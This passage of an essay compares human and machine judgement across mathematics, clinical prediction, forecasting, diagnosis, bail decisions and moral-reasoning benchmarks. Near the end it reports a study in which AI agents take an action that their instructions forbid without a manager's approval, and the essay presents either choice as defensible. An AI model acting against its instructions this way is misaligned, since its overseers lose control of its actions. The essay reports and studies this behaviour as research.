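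The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He set aside mathematicians' slips and considered only the methods they can see, on reflection, to be sound. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. But his repair assumes that mathematicians can know their methods are sound as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction on its own, even if the mind is not a machine.

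Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He believed the first, but knew that his theorem did not prove it. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Mathematicians make guesses and sometimes get them wrong, and a machine can do that too.

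### What the proofs of 2026 show

Late in 2026, machines began to solve some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it must take to solve a certain logic problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input.

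In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that papers dated December 4 give an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. It reports that the main result was proved in Lean.

These results can't be explained by what Turing called patience, which is searching through every possible proof. The number of possible proofs grows so fast with their length that such a search would never reach a deep one. The models needed some way to tell which steps were promising, and that is a large part of what mathematicians usually mean by intuition. Finding deep proofs therefore doesn't require anything that a computer can't have.

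The proofs neither weaken nor strengthen Lucas's argument. Everything that Lean certifies is a theorem of Lean's own formal system, so more such proofs would not show that a machine can establish a truth that its system cannot prove. They don't support Lucas either, since nearly all the theorems that people have proved can also be proved in a standard formal system. His argument fails now, as it did in 1961, because it requires knowledge of consistency that nobody can supply.

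### Emotion and the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people who had lost their judgement. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes Elliot, a businessman who had a brain tumour removed along with damaged frontal lobe tissue. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could discuss his options sensibly. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He described all this without apparent distress. Another patient with frontal damage spent almost half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, then simply agreed when Damasio suggested the second.

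Damasio proposed that bodily reactions to past outcomes become attached to options and steer people away from bad ones before they start to reason. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had devised a test, now known as the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards bring losses totalling $1,250, so players lose an average of $25 a card. The other two pay $50 a card with losses of $250 every ten cards, so players gain an average of $25 a card.

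Healthy players gradually moved to the modest decks, while patients like Elliot kept choosing the others. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients did not. The argument that people draw from this is:

1. People who lose the emotional signals behind their decisions judge badly, even if they can still reason.
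2. So good judgement requires emotion, and emotion requires a body.
3. Computers have neither.
4. So computers cannot judge well.

Later work has made the gambling evidence less convincing. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks look best at first because their losses come late. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did as well as healthy people, which suggests that they had trouble revising a first impression. Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal injuries, who receive much less feedback from their bodies, played normally. Elliot's ruined life still needs explaining, and emotion probably matters to human judgement, but the gambling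 task doesn't show that emotion works the way Damasio proposed.

Even if Damasio was right about people, the second premise assumes that anything that judges must do it the way people do. In his account, emotion marks options as good or bad based on experience. A very simple program could do this for the four decks by keeping a running average of what each one pays, and AlphaGo's value network did something comparable for Go positions.

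Such a program cannot decide what counts as a loss. In the gambling task, the experimenters put a dollar value on every card, but nobody does this in ordinary life, where feelings such as shame and pity help people notice that they have something to lose or someone to protect. Developers have to supply a substitute for these feelings through examples and ratings, and they may get it wrong.

### Likely words and no stake in the truth

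A newer argument concerns how language models produce text. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model's answer as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities. On this description, a conclusion is merely where the walk stops. They divide judgement into seven stages and find a gap between people and models at each.

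| Fault line | People | Language models, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perceive a physical and social world | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into pieces |
| Experience | Remember events and have concepts | Have statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
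| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Answer for their judgements | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

They use the word "Epistemia" for the result, in which people accept a plausible answer and feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. In their view the problem remains even when the answer is correct. Put as premises, their case is:

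1. A language model produces text by choosing likely continuations.
2. A system that works this way has no beliefs, cannot notice its own errors and has no stake in being right.
3. Judgement requires all of these.
4. So a language model does not judge, however good its answers are.

The second premise is a claim about what a system lacks, based on a description of how it produces words. A mathematician typing a proof also produces one word after another, and somebody could draw her proof as a path through a network of words. The drawing would leave out the mathematical reasoning she used to choose each word.

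In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. From the model's internal activity, they could work out which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Othello is a simple case, with a board of only 64 squares, but the experiment shows that a system trained to predict text can also model what the text describes.

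Some of the paper's other statements are too sweeping. It denies that models do any genuine reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026. It also treats models as fitted only to patterns of language, although developers now train them on whether their solutions are correct. On metacognition, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that, for some kinds of question, large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right.

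A model's "I'm not sure" is useful to the person relying on it if the model says it more often when it is wrong, even if the phrase is only a string of words, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say. Models are still unreliable at this, so the group is right to warn about confident, fluent answers, even though the theory behind the warning claims too much.

Part of the dispute is about the word "know". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Critics replied that the models know nothing and that suggesting otherwise is dangerous. The psychologists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call current systems "decoys", because success at a task can fool researchers into seeing a humanlike mind. According to the paper,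 people sometimes misread this as a denial that the systems have any capacities.

The argument that machines have nothing at stake is harder to dismiss, since a surgeon who may lose her licence has a reason to check her work that no program has. But stakes can also distort judgement, as they did for the doctor who wanted to send a child home because her shift was ending. A machine clearly cannot answer for the result. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over a person's task but never the responsibility for it.

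They accept some use of opaque systems because they treat judgement as a limited resource, which tiredness and overload use up. In their example, a commander faces threats on several fronts and is losing the capacity to think clearly. She might let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself so that she can attend to the decisions that need her. They would still avoid an opaque system by default unless it brings a clear benefit, and they want its users to know its limits, much as a handler knows an animal's.

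### Ability, understanding and experience

A claim about ability concerns what a machine can get right, and a good enough machine can refute it. Lucas and Penrose made such claims, as did Dreyfus about rule-based programs. The regress of rules and the argument from Damasio's patients are also about ability when people use them to show that machines must judge badly. None of these arguments establishes a limit in principle. The remaining obstacles, such as unrecorded cues and odd generalisations, are practical, and their importance will vary by task.

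The question of understanding is whether a machine gets things right because it grasps what makes them right. Most of the disagreements are about this question, and Wittgenstein's point about shared practice also belongs here. Performance is less direct evidence of understanding, though unfamiliar cases and experiments like the one with Othello can count for or against it. Two people might accept every result and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. That disagreement may matter a great deal in moral questions.

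Shakeri's claim that nothing is at stake for a machine is largely about experience, and so is the part of Damasio's case that concerns feeling. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. A patient who wants a scan read correctly may not care whether the machine feels, but someone who asks for forgiveness probably wants it to come from somebody who can forgive.

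## How human and machine judgement compare when tested

Giving the same cases to a machine and to human experts shows how often each is right, even if people disagree about whether the machine understands anything. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Trained people predicted, for instance, which prisoners would break parole or which recruits would make good pilots, and a formula made the same predictions from a few recorded facts. The formula did at least as well as the people in every study but one.

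In one of these studies, which Kahneman describes, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could read the student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one test, and it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

Many clinicians disliked this result, but it has held up fairly well. William Grove and colleagues (2000) compiled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, people were clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly even.

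### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

Statisticians usually choose the weights in a formula, meaning how much each fact counts, that best fit past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict well without weights chosen this way. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) described predicting whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. In one sample, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

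Dawes reported a study in which graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about them. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60. The researchers also worked out how much weight each graduate student seemed to give each fact, then applied those weights mechanically. These formulas reached 0.50, which was also better than the graduate students' own predictions.

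A copy can beat the original because it never has a bad day. If a judge's departures from her own rule have nothing to do with the outcome, then:

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of her rule × how consistently she follows it

A judge whose rule has an accuracy of 0.50, and who follows it with a consistency of 0.66, has an overall accuracy of 0.33, as in the Illinois study. All three figures are correlations. She may think she departs from the rule because she is sensitive to the individual student, but on average these departures make her less accurate.

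Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this sort of unwanted variation noise. Their 2021 book, *Noise*, describes an insurance company that measured it by having several underwriters, who set the prices of policies, price the same cases independently. The executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one sets a price of $9,500 and the other $16,700.

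These errors don't cancel out, because the insurer loses the customer when the premium is too high and loses money when it is too low. Suppose the right premium was $13,100. The two underwriters would be right on average, but each would be off by $3,600. A formula that always set the premium $1,000 too high would be biased but still more accurate than either of them.

Language models are less consistent than formulas. The software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers often combine several answers to reduce this variation.

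### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema that night. The sociologist uses a formula based on the professor's age, academic subject and introversion, which gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would disregard the formula.

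The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, and none of the 750 people in the sociologist's data had one. But the sociologist knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get about, and that going to the cinema means getting about, so he can reach the right conclusion about a case he has never seen.

People too often think they have found a good reason to override a formula. If the formula predicts that a professor will go out, a broken leg is a good reason to expect him to stay at home, but someone might expect the same because he seemed gloomy at lunch. When the prediction is a yes or a no, overriding the formula means giving the opposite answer, so it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person picks out. This is a demanding standard when the formula is right 80% of the time. A gloomy mood probably doesn't meet it, though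 a broken leg easily does.

A language model would very likely change its prediction on being told about the leg, but somebody would have to tell it.

Doctors sometimes notice things that nobody has written down. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 sick children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment of each child and whether they felt that something was wrong. They assessed 3,369 children as not seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. About 4% of these 46 children were seriously ill, compared with about 0.1% of the rest.

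The doctors' unease carried information that the formal assessment had missed, though this rests on only two children, and the doctors were also uneasy about 44 others who turned out to be fine. They often felt uneasy when a child was drowsy or did not laugh, and most of all when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones.

Claire Friedemann Smith and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of family doctors' gut feelings about cancer. The odds that a patient had cancer were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded such a feeling. This is weaker evidence that doctors pick up on cues missing from the notes, because some of those doctors were probably reacting to symptoms already recorded there.

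### Forecasting against the best people

Tetlock's political experts did badly at long-range prediction, but in later tournaments he found some people, called superforecasters, who were very good at forecasting events months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each forecast is a probability, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower average scores are better.

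Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a computer generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest comes from "market questions", taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on both. Their error on market questions was about 0.039 and the best AI system's was 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

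The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had caught up with superforecasters by July. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, by a small margin.

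The test comparing the overall scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the system about 41% of the time. The result fits equal accuracy well but doesn't prove it, because a small real difference could go undetected.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the human score is out of date. The superforecasters answered their questions in the summer of 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, though they normally work in teams. The AI systems are answering different questions two years later, so the institute adjusts the scores statistically for difficulty to compare them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also objects that some "market questions" are really about data, such as whether July 2026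 would be the warmest July on record. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objections are fair, and the institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Good Judgment's other objection is that a system can do well by copying the market. When an earlier model, GPT-4.5, received market prices along with the questions, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared all of ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices up to August 11. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 had done worse than the price and none had clearly beaten it, allowing for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The objection therefore applies to the human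 score too, and the market questions are poor evidence of whether people or machines can see something the market has missed.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of the old human score by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Good Judgment's earlier statement that the professionals won every season "by a large margin" was no longer true.

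Individually, the best people are still slightly ahead of the best bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Not all bots are skilled, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest too, but the Metaculus results support his new view.

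These forecasting tournaments mostly use questions that are settled within a few months, so they don't show that machines or people can predict political events many years ahead. They also supply the questions, so they don't test whether entrants can write good ones. Good Judgment reports that in its own trials, AI systems often wrote forecasting questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that didn't exist.

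### Diagnosis from a case file

Medical exams are a poor test of diagnosis because they give all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Microsoft built to imitate this, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near the tonsils, and that antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis.

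A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. At first it answered "Not Available" when the file didn't include a test, but this revealed that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. The researchers changed it to make up a plausible result. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. Another model then grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same.

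Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system revises its theories as results come in, whereas most medical AI takes all the information at once.

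Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The table gives the scores reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | Journal cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |

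This is a very large lead. The emergency cases matter more than the journal ones because they are closer to everyday hospital work. The physicians scored 14 points higher on the journal cases when they could use textbooks and online references, so some of the machine's advantage there probably comes from better recall of rare diseases. The physicians also worked alone, whereas in a hospital a generalist puzzled by one of these patients would call a specialist.

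The simulation doesn't include real patients, who forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes lie. A doctor who meets a patient can also see things like a child not laughing. In the test, another doctor has already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. The journal's cases also all end in a diagnosis worth publishing, so they can't show how often the system would look for a rare disease in somebody with a cold. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that the patient will recover. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them separately.

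Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already compared a different AI model's diagnoses of real emergency patients with doctors' diagnoses. The model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, did better than the doctors, according to Angelo (2026) in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) shows how this can happen. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves and then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the drug isn't working. After going through the patient's records, the model suggests that a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, may be the real cause. This reverses Meehl's example, because the crucial fact was in the record and the people missed it.

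### Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research comparing such scores with judges and found mixed results.

A machine's prediction about a defendant can be written as f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge can see but the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise from distractions such as the judge's tiredness or an irrelevant detail of the defendant's manner. The judge predicts better only if she gains more from U than she loses through noise and through weighing X badly.

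Risk scores used before trial are better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Given one defendant who went on to miss court or be arrested again and one who did neither, the scores rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Testing whether judges do better than an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have jailed him because of a threat he made in the courtroom, which the data don't include. He would then be more dangerous than those released defendants, and the assumption would make the algorithm look better than it is.

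Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem by using bail cases that courts had assigned to judges more or less at random, so that each judge's defendants should be similar. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

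The algorithm was better than the judges at choosing whom to jail. Strict judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These are upper estimates that rely on assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

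Judges in the study paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to copy the judges' decisions, and it too did better than the judges. In Dawes's Illinois example, almost half a century earlier, the copies had also done better than the people they copied.

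But Kleinberg tested a research algorithm, and courts mostly use simpler scores. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied one of these, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. It made more mistakes than judges working without it, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Courts that adopt a score because of Kleinberg's results may therefore be using a considerably worse tool than the one he tested.

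Some judges also beat the algorithm by using information that it lacks. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a small group did better. Both groups had more information than the algorithm, but only the successful judges knew which parts of it mattered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a poor predictor of misconduct.

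Sentencing is harder to compare, because a judge is also deciding what punishment the crime deserves. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) estimated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed a risk tool's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and slightly more people would have reoffended. People could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether that trade-off is good.

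### Which tasks favour people

How a machine's judgement compares with a person's depends mostly on whether the record contains the useful facts. When it does, as with students' grades or most bail cases, a machine weighs those facts more consistently than a person does, and even a crude formula is hard to beat. Interviews and courtroom appearances then mostly add noise, however informative they feel. But a machine's consistency can't make up for useful facts that are missing from the record.

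Clear outcomes help machines learn, and they also make it possible to tell whether a person or a machine judged better. Everyone can agree on whether a defendant came to court. Reoffending is harder to measure, because police records show arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Nobody can look up whether a sentence was just. When there is no clear outcome to check, neither people nor machines have been shown to judge well, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people are better at such questions.

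People once had a strong advantage over machines in judging rare events, because they could take account of a fact, such as a broken leg, that a formula had no input for. They still have that advantage over formulas with a few fixed inputs, but no longer reliably over language models that have learned from medical journals, since the physicians in Microsoft's test did worst on rare diseases. Machines are now probably good at judging rare events that appear in the literature, but people may still have the advantage when an event has no precedent or nobody has reported it to the machine yet.

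People's most durable advantage is being present, though it is narrower than it seems. It helped the Flemish doctors with a few children, and the judges who held an out-of-state address against defendants would have done better without knowing the address. The advantage can also shrink as people learn to record more. A surgery could add a box to its form for parents who say this illness is different, and a program could use the answer, but someone would still have to be in the room to ask the parents and to notice that the child wasn't laughing.

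## Whether a machine can discern what is right

Researchers can't score a machine's answers to moral questions as they score forecasts or diagnoses, because there is no outcome to check them against. They can check whether its answers agree with people's, but two advisers can agree for different reasons. Suppose a man has lost the money his sister lent him and asks two advisers whether to tell her. Both say he should tell her today. The first has noticed that she is about to sign a lease and is counting on the money, while the second says it because advisers usually recommend honesty about debts. If the sister were having a heart operation tomorrow, the first would probably tell him to wait until she had recovered, and the second would still say today.

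Both advisers show moral performance, meaning they give morally acceptable answers, but only the first shows moral competence, which requires giving those answers because one understands the reasons that make them right. Julia Haas and colleagues drew this distinction in *Nature* in 2026. They were concerned about what they called the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes this problem as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments.

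Nobody can directly observe an adviser's grasp of reasons, but researchers can test it by altering the case and checking whether the verdict changes. A competent adviser's verdict should change when something important in the case changes, but not when only the wording does.

### The philosophers' checklists

In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover and weighted the points by importance. A language model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and another model marks which points on the checklist it covers. The most capable models scored only about 60 to 75%.

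Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers had listed everything worth considering, while the models had written an answer. An answer usually includes only a few points, so a missing point doesn't show that the model failed to identify it. They therefore asked models to write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas. The table compares how much of the philosophers' checklists each model covered in its answers and in its own checklists.

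| Model | In its own checklist | In its written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three were among the leading models when Zhu and Lazar tested them, and they could clearly identify more considerations than they had included in their written analyses. The last two are small, old models that can run on a laptop, yet one of them covered more considerations than Gemini. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. It could equally mean that listing considerations is easy, and that a test based on it can't distinguish good judges from mediocre ones.

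A longer list is also more likely to include any given point. Zhu and Lazar took 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, and looked for considerations that only the models or only the philosophers raised. The models still had more than twice as many. But much of what the models added was advice about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the argument to the conclusion. The philosophers more often added a particular consequence, such as damage to someone's career or to trust between two people. The models did better on some concrete matters, including deception and shame.

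Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' wording made the original test too hard. The instructions told the philosophers to write points that most good answers would include, but many of their points were narrower than that. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the points as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed. The average score for written analyses then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This is weaker evidence than the checklist comparison, because looser wording would raise almost anybody's score, and an AI model chose which points to reword.

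No philosophers wrote analyses for the original test, so nobody knows what they would score, and 70% might be poor or excellent. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic problem, that an answer can mention a consideration without using it. A checklist gives an answer credit for mentioning the sister's operation in its second paragraph, even if the answer then recommends telling her today.

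Kierans and colleagues also point out that such tests cover only the features their designers thought of. The writer of a dilemma has already done some of the discerning, by keeping what seemed to matter and leaving out most of the situation. The doctor who nearly sent a feverish child home realized that the decisive fact was her own wish to finish her shift, which no written account of the case would have included. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail when it has to discern for itself what matters.

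### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' verdicts and the reasons behind them. Three people judged each of 500 short cases from an existing collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89% of the time.

In one group of cases, each person or model that judged an action wrong also had to choose reasons from ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and gratitude. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of reasons by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

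The reasons given by people and models had an average overlap of 0.35, only slightly lower than the 0.42 among the people themselves. The leading models were much more alike, with an overlap of 0.69. Someone who asks three AI models for advice will therefore mostly hear the same reasons, whereas three friends would probably give different ones, so the models' agreement counts for less than it seems to.

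Machidon and colleagues avoid treating a model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached its verdict. The same caution applies to people, who are often wrong about why they decided something.

Two people who both care about preventing harm can still reach different verdicts if one adds up the harm to everybody and the other refuses to sacrifice one person for the rest. Kierans and colleagues complain that most tests of AI morality measure whether a model cares about what people care about, and few measure whether it can apply a moral principle correctly to a case.

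### Whether the verdicts are consistent

A person who thinks that cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should also think that cruelty is worse than disrespect. Mathematicians call this property transitivity. Someone whose judgements lack it can't be ranking the wrongs by how bad they are, however they explain each judgement.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models. They asked each model which of two wrongs was worse, using one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physically hurting someone, being unfair, or betraying one's own group. Each model compared all 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. For each choice, they recorded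 the probability that the model gave to each answer.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers that the model favoured fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts, because there are 5,040 ways to rank seven wrongs but over two million possible patterns of answers to the 21 pairs. But the models often favoured an answer only slightly. When every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%, only eight sets fitted a ranking, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

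The order of the two options strongly affected the models' choices. Each model judged each of the six sets in both orders, which gave 30 comparisons. In 26 of these, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but when the researchers swapped the options, it came second from the bottom.

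Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest, much like most people's. For three of the models, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. A published profile of a model's values may therefore not describe any of the decisions the model makes.

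These results apply to models from early 2026 that answered immediately, with reasoning switched off, so they roughly measure the models' initial judgements. Reasoning might make the choices more consistent. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options, and it is still unclear whether models' judgements shift more.

Libert and colleagues tested how nine models act as agents in three workplace dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to step in, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that gave the same facts and figures in different words, and ran each version 100 times at every level of seriousness.

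In the most extreme case, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the difference exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma. The researchers consider either choice in these dilemmas defensible, so the results show that the models were inconsistent, not necessarily that they chose badly.

The same models also responded sensibly to the stakes. In another dilemma, an agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Averaged over the five versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension. A model can therefore track the important features well on average and still be erratic in the one case where a person needs its decision.

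Consistency can also be a mistake. In the third dilemma, a customer of a financial service asked how it handled personal data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the details, which was defensible. But it often still gave them after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. The model kept following a good principle when the reason for it no longer applied, like the adviser who would tell the sister about the money on the eve of her operation.

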